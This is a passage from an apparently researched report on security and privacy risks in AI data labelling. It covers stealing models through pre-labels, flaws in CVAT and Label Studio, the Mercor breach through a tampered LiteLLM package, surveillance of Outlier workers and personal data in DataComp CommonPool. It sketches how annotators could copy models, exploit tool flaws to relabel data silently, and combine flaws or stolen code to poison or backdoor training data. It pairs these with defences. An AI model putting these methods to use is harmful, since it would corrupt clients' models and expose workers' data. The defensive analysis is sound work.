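Each pre-label shows the annotator how the model classifies one item, so someone who saves enough items and pre-labels could train a copy of the model. This is called model extraction, and *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) shows that it closely resembles active learning. In active learning, a model picks an item x, and a person who knows the correct rule f* returns the label f*(x). An attacker extracting a model also picks x, but gets f*(x) from the victim's model. Both methods try to learn f* from as few labels as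 possible.

Suppose Sally's model rejects any gear with a scratch longer than some hidden limit between 0 and 10 mm. An attacker who can submit any picture starts with a 5 mm scratch, learns which half of the range contains the limit, and keeps halving. Ten queries locate the limit to within 0.01 mm. With scratches of random lengths, the attacker would need roughly a thousand queries. In general, the number of queries needed for an error of ε grows with log(1/ε) when the attacker halves the range, instead of with 1/ε when the lengths are random.

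Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this approach against models with a straight boundary between two classes. They could copy most of them with $0.09 worth of queries to Amazon's prediction service, which is about 900 queries at the listed price of $0.0001 each. Sally's inspector sees 200 photographs a day and would receive that many pre-labels in less than a week. But image models are far more complicated than these, and the inspector normally cannot choose the photographs.

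Active learning may partly make up for this, because it sends the inspector uncertain items, which lie near the boundary between classes, where a thief would want to look. But Sally retrains the model after every round, so the pre-labels come from several slightly different models. Click-based tools may reveal more, because an annotator can click all over an image and get a new outline from the model each time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied paid prediction services, so their prices are only a loose guide to what an annotator could do.

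A stolen copy of the model has commercial value. It may also help an attacker design items that active learning will select, although Zhi and colleagues' attack worked only when the attacker had the victim model's exact parameters.

### Which defences have researchers tested?

**Hiding some suggestions.** A developer can hide the suggestions on a random sample and compare the labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested this while relabelling four image datasets. At least 11 people chose a class for each object after seeing a proposed class, and for a small sample the researchers also collected answers without the proposal. They then used the difference to correct the labels:

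| Images | Extra support for the proposed class | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | 16.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Pascal VOC | 7.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Cityscapes | 6.1 points | 5.5 points |
| COCO, animals | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| KITTI | −1.8 points | −1.5 points |

The proposals came from earlier annotators rather than a model, but the method would be the same. It works well for measuring a general tendency to agree, but is weaker against a tampered model that mislabels one rare defect. If that defect appears in 0.5% of Sally's 20,000 photographs and she hides 5% of the pre-labels, only about five photographs with the defect will have their pre-labels hidden. She could hide more of the pre-labels for the defects that matter most.

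A second person can label the item without seeing the model's suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues had one group work without suggestions, and comparing its labels with those of the other groups showed how far the suggestions had shifted them. Labelling everything twice would cancel most of the savings, so a developer would probably do it only for a sample. None of the studies here tested this method against a tampered model.

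The second label can also come from a different model. This should help against subliminal learning, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. It is less reliable against prompt injection, because more than half of the attacks on one open model also worked on another.

**Limits on confidence scores and queries.** Hiding the model's confidence scores is sensible, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues carried out their attacks using only the labels. They also tested a defence that gives random wrong answers. It raised the cost of copying a simple model from $0.09 to $3.65, which is still trivial. In a labelling tool, it would also show false suggestions to honest annotators. A more selective defence, which changes its answers depending on the query, withstood existing active-learning attacks but failed against ordinary training on a fixed set of examples.

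Limits on an annotator's queries are still only a proposal. A tool could refuse pictures that annotators upload themselves, cap the number of clicks per image and flag accounts that request unusually many suggestions. These limits would make it harder for an annotator to choose informative queries, but the annotator could still save every pre-label they receive during normal work.

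## How secure is the labelling software itself?

Labelling software has security flaws, and some would let a person with an ordinary account change other people's labels. Such changes could make a dataset inaccurate even if its annotators labelled it correctly. Researchers have published many flaws in CVAT and Label Studio, two popular open-source labelling tools, but none of the public records discussed here describes an attack that used any of these flaws.

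A labelling tool is an attractive target because it connects data, models and users that a company would otherwise keep apart. According to Label Studio's security guide, the tool keeps annotations in its own database and fetches the images, text or audio from outside storage. Its server therefore has access to both the labels and the raw data. Labelling tools can also run models that suggest labels, and many outside users log in to them. If a company hires a labelling supplier, dozens of people it doesn't know may log in to a system with access to its photographs.

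Most of the evidence comes from a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high.

### A video tracker that could run an attacker's code

One of the most serious flaws in CVAT came from its interactive assistance, in the tracking models that follow an outlined gear through a video. Between frames, the software saves the tracker's state, which the model needs to find the gear again. Some ways of saving data in Python, the usual language for such models, can store instructions along with the data, and loading a doctored copy runs them.

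Two of CVAT's trackers, TransT and SiamMask, loaded their saved state unsafely. According to the CVE Program's *CVAT allows remote code execution via tracker Nuclio functions* (2025), anyone with an account could use this to run code of their choice (remote code execution) in the tracker's container, a partly isolated environment on the server. Trackers that users wrote themselves could have the same flaw if they saved their state in a similar way.

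The container limits the damage, and the official score is based on the assumption that other systems are unaffected. But an intruder inside the container could probably see the frames sent for tracking and alter the outlines returned to annotators. Altering the outlines would have the same effect as tampering with the model that suggests them, but the intruder would not need to supply a model or poison its training data.

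Automatic labelling also brought two milder flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73221* (2026) describes one that let a low-level user view and cancel other people's requests for pre-labels. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73219* (2026) describes another that let a user block automatic labelling of someone else's task. Both mainly cause delay, and neither gives an intruder control over the labels.

### Scripts that act in another user's name

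Label Studio had a cross-site scripting flaw in its keyboard shortcut settings. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script in a web page, and the browser of anyone who opens the page runs it with that person's access. According to the CVE Program's *Label Studio vulnerable to full account takeover* (2026), a planted script could run when other users opened ordinary pages and collect their access tokens, which are secret strings that let software act for a user. An annotator who obtained an administrator's token could read and change labels as the administrator, and a log of the changes would probably show the administrator's name.

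The CVE Program published this flaw on 12 January 2026 with a link to the corrected code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted the same day that a demonstration of the attack existed. The first Label Studio release to include the correction was version 1.23.0, dated 13 March in the *Release notes*. Anyone who waited for a release was exposed for two months after the flaw became public.

The official record scores the flaw's severity at 8.6, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, gives it 5.4 on an older version of the scale. CERT.hr rates the harm to secrecy and integrity as low, which seems too lenient for a labelling project, where one stolen administrator account may control every label.

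CVAT had the same type of flaw in its annotation guides, the instructions that annotators read before they start work. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44369* (2026) describes one case, which the developers fixed in version 2.64.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-65986* (2026) describes a second, which they fixed in version 2.67.0. The next version added guides for audio tasks without the usual filter for scripts, a flaw that lasted until version 2.70.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73220* (2026). The attacker must be able to write or edit a guide, so a dishonest project manager is more likely to be responsible than an annotator.

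### Access to another organisation's labels and images

Sometimes a server checks that a user has logged in but not whether that user may see the item they ask for. NVD's *CVE-2026-76073 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in Label Studio. Any logged-in user could read, change or delete annotations belonging to other organisations on the same server. The software checked whether a task belonged to the user's organisation, but it did not make the same check for annotations.

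Suppose Sally's supplier keeps several clients' projects on one server. An annotator who works for a competitor could then change the labels on her gears from "cracked" to "sound". Majority voting would not help, because the annotator could change all five inspectors' answers for the same gear. Even a server with only one organisation may be at risk, since the permission check accepts any logged-in account, whether annotator or administrator.

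*Label Studio through 1.23.0 Cross-Organization Storage URI Resolution*, a record published by the security company VulnCheck, describes a related flaw. A user who set up a separate organisation on the server could obtain files from cloud storage that other organisations had connected. VulnCheck rates the flaw as a threat to confidentiality only.

Together, the two flaws would remove the main obstacle to a backdoor attack like FLIP, which needs most of the images and the ability to change chosen labels. The storage flaw could give an attacker the missing images, and the annotation flaw would let them change the labels. Nobody has demonstrated this combination.

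CVAT has had flaws that threatened the images rather than the labels. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64485* (2025) reports that an ordinary user could overwrite files in a shared folder connected to the tool. The official severity score is only 5.3, but someone who can replace photographs before annotators see them can carry out a clean-label attack. Another flaw let users with staff accounts give themselves full control of the server. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-23526* scores that flaw 8.8, and it had been present since CVAT's first full version.

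### Requests from inside the company network

A company's internal machines usually reject connections from outside but may accept requests from the labelling server. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets the server to make such a request. A common target is the cloud metadata service, which gives a rented server information about itself and often temporary passwords for other services.

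Label Studio lets users import data from a web address. By default, it also accepts addresses inside the company's network, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72560* (2026) records as a flaw. A setting can block these addresses, but it is off by default. According to Label Studio's guide, this helps people who work with data on their own machines, and owners should turn the setting on in production. A user who installs the tool without reading the guide is therefore exposed.

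The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-47116* also describes two ways to bypass the setting in versions before 1.11.0. GitLab's advisory database describes an earlier flaw of the same type in the storage settings, where error messages showed the user the internal machine's full response.

A newer flaw concerns webhooks, which are messages the tool sends automatically to another program after an event such as the completion of a label. VulnCheck's *Label Studio through 1.23.0 SSRF via Unvalidated Webhook URL* reports that the tool does not check where these messages go. A user could direct them at internal systems or use them to send annotation data to an outside address. Webhooks can run unattended, so this could leak every new label until someone checks the list of addresses.

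### Which flaws would allow silent relabelling?

CVE records rate the effects on secrecy and integrity separately. All six of the main flaws rate high for secrecy, but only three rate high for integrity:

| Flaw | Severity | Effect on secrecy | Effect on integrity | Affected versions | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAT: code in the tracker (CVE-2025-23045) | 8.7 | High | High | 1.1.0 to just before 2.26.0 | Version 2.26.0 |
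| Label Studio: others' annotations (CVE-2026-76073) | 8.7 | High | High | Up to 1.23.0 | None listed by 28 August 2026 |
| Label Studio: planted scripts (CVE-2026-22033) | 8.6 | High | High | Up to 1.22.0 | Version 1.23.0 |
| Label Studio: webhooks (CVE-2026-85179) | 8.4 | High | Low | Up to 1.23.0 | Code change, but no release listed by 3 December 2026 |
| Label Studio: others' cloud storage (CVE-2026-85211) | 8.3 | High | None | Up to 1.23.0 | None listed by 5 September 2026 |
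| Label Studio: imports (CVE-2026-72560) | 6.5 | High | None | Up to a development version of 1.24.0 | Protective setting, off by default |

The annotation flaw gives an intruder the most direct way to change labels unnoticed, because the server treats changes to the stored labels as authorised edits. An intruder with a stolen token can do the same, but only within the token owner's permissions. The tracker flaw is less direct, since annotators may notice and correct a bad outline. The three request and storage flaws mainly threaten secrecy, but an intruder who steals a password with write access to storage could also tamper with data.

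As the last column shows, CVAT's developers had a corrected version for every CVAT flaw described here. For the annotation and storage flaws in Label Studio, OSV's *CVE-2026-76073* (2026) and *CVE-2026-85211* (2026) list public reports in the maker's code repository but no correction, so attackers could read about the flaws while users had no fix to install.

OSV's *CVE-2026-85179* (2026) lists version 1.23.0 as the fix for the webhook flaw, but its description includes 1.23.0 among the affected versions. An owner who relied on the listed fix, or on scanning software that reads it, could wrongly conclude that 1.23.0 was safe.

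### No recorded attacks, but weak evidence of safety

There is little sign that attackers have exploited the published flaws. CISA recorded no exploitation of the CVAT tracker flaw, but made that entry on the day the flaw became public. CraftedSignal's *IDOR Vulnerability in Label Studio Annotation API* (2026) and *Authorization Bypass in Label Studio Storage URI Resolution* (2026) report that the annotation and storage flaws are not on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85179* (2026) had found no exploitation of the webhook flaw by 3 December and estimated a 0.2% chance of any in the next 30 days.

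These sources include an attack only if somebody noticed it. People may notice stolen passwords or a crashed server, but they would probably mistake a few hundred changed labels for ordinary errors. Intruders have breached at least one labelling supplier, Mercor, but none of these sources links a breach to CVAT or Label Studio.

Most of the flaws also require an account, but this offers limited protection because labelling projects give accounts to many strangers, and AlgorithmWatch found a black market in accounts for AI training work. One older Label Studio flaw did not require an account. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1504* (2026), an attacker only had to persuade a victim to open a crafted link.

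The number of published flaws is a poor measure of how secure a tool is. The catalogue page *cvat-ai* lists 15 in CVAT between August 2022 and January 2026, and at least six more had appeared by the end of August. But anyone can read an open-source tool's code, and one careful reader can add several entries. VulnCheck credits one researcher, George Chen, with both the storage and the webhook flaws in Label Studio, both of which became public on the same day. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1502* (2026) credits an AI tool with finding the planted-script flaw, which people then confirmed. If such tools become common, the lists will grow faster even if the software improves.

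Outsiders can inspect closed labelling tools much less thoroughly than open-source ones such as CVAT, and a company that runs its tool as an online service can fix a flaw without telling anyone. A closed tool with no published flaws may be safer than CVAT, or nobody may have looked for flaws. A buyer could ask the company for the results of an independent security test, which would be better evidence than a lack of published flaws.

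### How can an owner reduce the risk?

Updating CVAT to version 2.72.0 or later fixes all the CVAT flaws described here. Owners who cannot update from a version before 2.26.0 should shut down the two trackers. Updating Label Studio to 1.23.0 fixes only the planted-script flaw, so its owners should also turn on the protection against internal requests, restrict webhooks to approved addresses and check whether a newer release fixes the rest.

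Until it does, CraftedSignal advises limiting the server to trusted users and searching its logs for ordinary accounts that request unusually many annotations. A supplier with several clients could also give each client a separate server. This costs more to run, but a missing check between organisations does no harm on a server that hosts only one organisation.

Helper functions need the same separation. The tracker's flaw did not expose the rest of CVAT's server because the tracker ran in a container. An owner can limit what an intruder could do from such a container by giving it no internet access and no storage passwords. Running a separate container for each project would also stop an intruder in one client's tracker from seeing another client's video. Even with these measures, a tampered tracker could still return bad outlines for its own project.

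Storage permissions determine how much an intruder can reach through the tool. Label Studio lets owners use different credentials for each project, and its paid edition supports short-lived ones. Sally's tool needs permission to read the current job's photographs and save labels somewhere else, but not to overwrite the photographs or read last year's. She should also limit who can add files to the connected storage, because OSV's *CVE-2026-47682* (2026) describes a CVAT flaw that let someone with that access overwrite files on the labelling server.

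Owners can also configure storage to accept connections only from the labelling tool's servers. Labelbox, whose tool is closed-source, recommends this in *Enhance security with IP address allow-list* because it protects the data even if the access keys leak. This restriction would not fully stop the Label Studio storage flaw, since the server can fetch the file itself and pass it to the intruder.

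The most useful safeguard for labels is a record of every change. Label Studio's paid edition keeps a history of annotations for each project, which an owner can filter by date. But a change made with a stolen token appears under the victim's name, and an intruder who controls the server may be able to edit any history kept inside the tool.

At the end of each day, Sally can therefore export the 200 labels her inspector has approved and save a copy where the labelling tool cannot change it. Before training, software compares the saved labels with those in the tool, and she investigates any difference that no recorded correction explains. This catches changes made after the export but not earlier ones. She can protect the photographs in the same way by saving a hash of each one when she uploads it. Strict hash checks work better for her factory than for the web, because nobody has a good reason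 to resize her photographs after the upload.

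## What do labelling suppliers hold about clients and workers, and what happens when it leaks?

A labelling supplier holds its clients' instructions and data as well as its workers' passports, face scans and bank details, so one intruder may be able to steal both. Suppliers also monitor their workers to prevent fraud, which gives an intruder more data to steal. In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which supplies several leading AI laboratories, through a compromised piece of open-source software. The group that claimed responsibility said it took about four terabytes of data.

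### What a supplier has on file

Sally's supplier would hold her photographs and a short guide to judging them. The guide might include a rule that inspectors ignore any scratch under 2 mm unless it is on a gear tooth. A supplier to a chatbot developer holds much longer guides, along with rubrics, which list the points a reply earns for each quality the developer wants.

| Material | What it contains | What a thief could do with it |
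|---|---|---|
| Instructions and rubrics | The client's rules for judging an item | Copy the client's standards, or learn which errors reviewers look for |
| Prompts and preference data | Questions, a model's replies and the annotators' choices | Train another model |
| Raw items | Photographs of an unreleased gear, or users' chats | Learn the client's plans, or expose the people in the data |
| Identity records | Passports, selfies and measurements of faces | Open accounts in a worker's name |
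| Job interviews | Video, voice and work history | Imitate the worker |
| Monitoring records | Screenshots and logs of activity | Read whatever was on the screen |
| Payment records | Bank and tax details | Commit financial fraud |

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and two other work platforms, allows the company to ask workers for government ID and a social security number. It may also collect selfies and video at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Scale, or a contractor such as the identity-checking company Persona, can turn these into measurements of the worker's face. Scale may keep the measurements for up to two years after the worker last uses the service.

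Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, was shorter than the following year's terms. It mentioned proof of identity "in certain instances" and identity checks that workers had opted into, but not face measurements or repeated scans. Scale may have started collecting more in the meantime, or its lawyers may have described the same practice more fully.

The 2025 policy also lets Scale give clients a worker's name, location, education and other résumé details, so these could leak from a client as well.

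Some of the material suppliers hold belongs to people and companies that have no dealings with them. RTÉ describes reports that OpenAI, through a supplier called Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real files from their past and current jobs, including spreadsheets and code. A former employer might never learn that a supplier has its files, and chatbot users are in a similar position. According to Fortune (2025), contractors who worked on Meta projects through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr saw unredacted personal details in users' conversations.

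### How attackers reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, two years after its founding.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack began when a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and obtained the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a free Python library that connects programs to AI services. It often runs on machines that also store the passwords for those services, which makes it a good place to hide code that steals them.

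In late March 2026 (The Next Web and one of the lawsuits give the date as 27 March), TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. One ran its hidden code when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component, and the other ran whenever Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. Both collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud storage and databases, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

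The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. But LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, so in an average 40 minutes there are about

97,000,000 / (30 × 24 × 60) × 40 ≈ 90,000 downloads

Many of these would have been requests for older versions, and one company's automatic systems can download a package hundreds of times. Even so, the figure helps explain how such a short attack could affect "thousands of companies", as Mercor put it. A company that waited two days before installing any new release would have avoided both versions, but it would also receive urgent security fixes two days late unless it made exceptions for them.

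The Next Web does not explain how the intruders got from stolen passwords to Mercor's files. After the breach, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and began to auction the data. Security researchers believe the group was working with TeamPCP.

The files on offer supposedly included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents, roughly 4.15 terabytes in total. Compliance Hub also lists internal Slack messages, support tickets and settings for Mercor's private network.

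### Clients pause and contractors sue

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. By 4 April Anthropic had not commented publicly, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. These responses are weak evidence of which laboratory lost most, because Meta may have had more material at Mercor than OpenAI did, or may just have been more cautious.

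Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, and Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that there were at least seven by 22 April. Hausfeld, a law firm with a page for people affected, *Mercor Data Breach*, filed one of them on 21 April. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists claims including negligence, breach of privacy, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment.

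It is easy to lose track of who has said what about this breach, because reports often run the claims together:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| The intruders took about four terabytes | The attackers and court filings. The Next Web also words the total as Mercor's own finding |
| Names and social security numbers of more than 40,000 people may have leaked | Lawsuits and press reports |
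| Recorded interviews and identity documents leaked | The attackers and the plaintiffs |
| Face data and screenshots of workers' computers leaked | The plaintiffs |
| Clients' training methods leaked | Press reports, as a possibility that the laboratories were investigating |
| Mercor failed to protect the data adequately | The plaintiffs |

The suits were at most three weeks old when these reports appeared, and none of the reports describes a court finding on any of the claims.

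In one complaint, the plaintiffs argue that Mercor relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it well enough. That may be hard to prove, since the malicious versions disappeared within the hour and affected thousands of other companies. The plaintiffs might do better to ask why passwords stolen from one system gave access to so much else. If the attackers' list is accurate, the intruders reached source code, interviews, identity papers and internal messages, and there is rarely a good reason for one set of passwords to give access to all of these.

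### One supplier, several rival laboratories

Competing laboratories often use the same supplier, so one breach can expose all of them. Suppose that four laboratories use suppliers that each have a 5% chance of a breach in any year:

| Chance in one year | Four separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular laboratory's data leaks | 5% | 5% |
| At least one laboratory's data leaks | 18.5% | 5% |
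| All four laboratories' data leak | 0.0006% | 5% |

In this example, sharing a supplier does not make a leak more likely for any one laboratory, and it makes a year without any leak more likely. But when the supplier does leak, all four laboratories lose their data together. In practice, attackers are probably also more likely to target a shared supplier, because one intrusion gets them four laboratories' secrets.

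The figures for separate suppliers are based on the assumption that breaches happen independently. Breaches may not be independent, because suppliers with different owners and clients can install the same package, such as LiteLLM, in the same hour. A laboratory that moves its work to another supplier may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

Splitting work among several suppliers doesn't help a laboratory much either. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 14%, though each leak would expose only part of the work. Splitting is worthwhile if the secret is the combination, such as a full list of the subjects a laboratory is buying data on, but not if every supplier needs a copy of the same confidential rubric, because any one leak could then expose it.

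A supplier's ownership can also put client data at risk, even without a break-in. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* lists Meta's competitors OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's customers. Those customers have to rely on Scale to keep their data from Meta, Scale's largest outside shareholder, although the stake does not mean that Meta sees the data.

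### Client documents open to anyone with a link

Confidential documents can also leak because of a wrong sharing setting. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked "confidential". noyb's announcement also links to an Inc. magazine report on a leaked Scale AI database with details of projects for the same three companies.

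Open links are convenient for a supplier whose freelancers join and leave projects every day, because nobody has to manage each person's access. But a freelancer who leaves for a competitor can keep reading the instructions and pass the link to someone else, all without a break-in that a security team could notice. Sally's supplier could prevent this by requiring people to open each document with a named account and closing the account when its owner leaves the project, though this would take some administrative work.

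### Would a competitor gain much from the files?

None of the main items in the attackers' list of Mercor files is clearly a client's training data. If client material was taken, it may be in the database, the Slack messages or the support tickets. The total size of the files is weak evidence either way, because a laboratory's complete rubrics could take up less space than one recorded interview.

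A competitor that obtained another laboratory's rubric for judging legal advice might save its own lawyers weeks of work, because they could start from a tested marking scheme, but it would still have to pay experts to apply the scheme and then train a model on the results. Finished preference data would save more money, but the annotators would have compared replies from the other laboratory's model, perhaps an old version, so their choices would probably be less useful for training a different model. A list of current projects could be valuable for a few months, since it would show which weaknesses the laboratory was paying to correct before its next release.

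The Next Web argues that the loss of training methods matters most, because a competitor can recreate a dataset more easily than a method. This is partly convincing, since leaked documents make it much easier to copy a method that outsiders could not work out for themselves. But a supplier's documents cover only the part of training that involves its annotators, and specialists who work for several suppliers already carry some of this knowledge between laboratories. A laboratory that used stolen files would also run a serious legal risk, and might well decide that a rubric was not worth it.

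The files could be more useful to someone who wants to poison a client's data. The source code may show how the supplier picks gold questions and combines annotators' votes. Miao and colleagues' attack relied on knowing how votes are combined. An ordinary annotator would rarely know this, but a buyer of the stolen code might. A saboteur with the rubrics could also choose errors that reviewers don't check for.

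Workers cannot recover as easily as clients. A laboratory can rewrite a rubric and Mercor can change its passwords, but contractors cannot change their faces, and replacing a social security number is difficult. The harm may also come years later, when victims would struggle to trace it to this breach.

### The complaints about Outlier

A supplier may also pass on workers' data as part of its normal business. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, a platform that noyb says has more than 900,000 freelance workers. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb filed one complaint each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

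The complaints each concern one worker, and together they allege that Outlier tracks people while they work, makes them repeat biometric identity checks and ignores requests for copies of their data. The checks, by Persona, require identity papers and a video of the worker's face. The complaints describe them as invasive and say that workers aren't told why they must repeat them. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that four workers got no reply when they requested their data, at times ranging from December 2025 to May 2026.

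A tracker is code in a web page that reports a visitor's activity to another company. The Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026. The recording shows connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and four other services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Reuters found mentions of up to 19 trackers in the complaints. DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and the security collective Reversing.Works identified 16 trackers in a report published on 15 October, according to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article by the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. The counts could all be correct, because a website can load different trackers on different pages or days.

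**Session recordings.** The French complaint alleges that Fullstory, a service that records how people use websites, logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of an entire work session. Software of this kind can save the page and a timed list of changes to it, then redraw the session later without having filmed the screen.

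If such a recording includes the text on the page, it may include the client's prompts and the chatbot's replies. A tracking company that the client never hired could then hold the client's confidential material. Recording software can often hide chosen parts of a page, so a client should ask its supplier whether this feature is switched on for task pages.

A recording of network traffic is good evidence that a page contacted certain companies, but weaker evidence of what those companies did with the data. Five workers are also too few to show how many of the 900,000 had the same experience. The DiPLab report also draws on 35 interviews, which can show how workers experience the platform, but most workers would not know which trackers a page loads.

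Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and told reporters that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policies do disclose some of what noyb complains about, including tracking technologies and the sharing of personal information with social networks and advertisers for marketing. A worker who read this might still not expect LinkedIn's code on the page where they do confidential work. It is up to regulators to decide whether the disclosure and consent meet the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), none had found any wrongdoing by 3 November.

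Sharing of this kind seems to be common in workplace monitoring. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine monitoring platforms, and all nine shared details such as workers' names and email addresses with other companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. These were general office tools, so the result isn't evidence about Outlier, but it suggests that a supplier can cause such a leak just by installing a popular product.

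### A screenshot every minute

Scale runs its own screen-monitoring tool on some projects. According to a notice dated 19 August 2026, as described by Popular AI, the tool takes a screenshot of the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, private messages and information about third parties. Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions for cases such as investigations. According to the notice, the tool does not record from the webcam or microphone.

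Scale says that contributors activate the tool themselves. They may refuse, but then they cannot do paid work on the projects that require it. Scale stresses consent in its public statement, but in the notice it cites its own legitimate interests, not consent, as the legal basis for the tool.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this produces. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, generates

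60 × 8 × 5 = 2,400 pictures a week

With 1,000 such workers, the supplier would hold about 2.4 million pictures at any time, even if it deleted each one after seven days. Scale justifies the tool partly as a way to protect confidential projects, but many of the pictures would show the client's tasks, so the tool also makes extra copies of those tasks.

Scale can suspend an account or withhold pay based on automated checks of these pictures, in severe cases after a single picture. The 1,000 workers would produce 480,000 pictures a day. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, about five workers a day would be falsely accused. A supplier that acts on single pictures therefore needs a person to review the flagged ones and a quick way for workers to appeal.

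### Does monitoring prevent enough fraud to justify the risk?

The account market that AlgorithmWatch described is a real problem for suppliers, and a client with a confidential project has good reason to care who reads its instructions. Scale argues that its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure that it pays people correctly. Eastern Eye quotes a source who also describes the monitoring software as a way to pay accurately, not as continuous surveillance. This is plausible for hourly work, because the supplier would otherwise have to take the worker's word for the hours.

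Repeated face checks should work best against accounts that someone has sold outright, because the buyer has the login but not the seller's face, and the seller has little reason to help a month later. They should work less well against rented accounts, because an owner who takes a share of the pay has a strong reason to appear on camera whenever Outlier asks. Checks at unpredictable times would make this harder, but they would also interrupt honest workers more.

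Screenshots could reveal an annotator who pastes tasks into a chatbot, unless the annotator opens the chatbot on a phone. They are of little use against deliberate mislabelling, because they show only the label, which the supplier already has. The suppliers' public arguments include no figures for how much fraud the checks prevent, so it is hard to judge whether monthly checks would work nearly as well as weekly ones.

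The Mercor breach made the case against monitoring much stronger. If the plaintiffs are right, intruders took face data and screenshots that Mercor had collected from its own contractors. Stolen identity papers and interview videos that a supplier collected to prevent account fraud could also help criminals open new accounts in other people's names, adding to the market in false accounts.

How much an intruder can take depends partly on how long the supplier keeps data. If 1,000 workers leave a platform each month and the supplier keeps their face data for two years after they leave, it holds the faces of 24,000 former workers at any time. If it deletes the data after 30 days, it holds about 1,000. The supplier needs stored faces to recheck current workers, but that doesn't justify keeping the faces of people who have left.

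An old face scan may be the only way to recognise someone who loses an account for fraud and applies again under another name. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the scans of banned workers longer, but they are probably a small minority. For everyone else, a supplier could record the result of the identity check, then delete the passport image and the video. It could also leave the images with the company that does the checking, though a company that does this for many suppliers becomes a shared target.

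## How are the people who appear in the data exposed?

Many of the people in a training set have never heard of the company that labelled it. A collector may have scraped their CVs, an annotator may watch footage of them undressing, and the trained model may output their email addresses. Scraping and exposure to annotators are well documented. Leaks from the model mostly involve text that was repeated many times in training, although people whose data is used in the last stages of training are at greater risk.

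### Passports, CVs and faces in a public dataset

DataComp CommonPool is a public list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, which its curators released in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. Users have downloaded DataComp's datasets more than two million times. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched CommonPool for personal information.

The 12.8 billion items were too many to inspect by hand, so in April 2025 the researchers downloaded the official small version, a random 0.1% of the list. About a fifth of its 12.8 million links no longer worked. The researchers used one program to extract text from the remaining images and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag possible names, card numbers and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio often flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers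 counted only the items they had confirmed by eye.

The dataset contained images of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One of the social security numbers was on a military document that had been posted on social media from an account in the person's name. The dataset's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

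The search for CVs had several steps. The researchers downloaded 3,634 images containing words such as "resume" or "curriculum vitae", and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for each person online, and confirmed 168 whose CV matched a public profile or news article on at least three details. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the estimate for the whole is:

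168 × 1,000 = 168,000 CVs

With sampling error, the estimate ranges from 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed CVs without the English keywords and people with no public profile. Some of the 168 CVs included a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The applicants presumably wrote their CVs for employers, and most of the CVs with a traceable date went online before 2022.

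### Why the automatic blurring missed 100 million images

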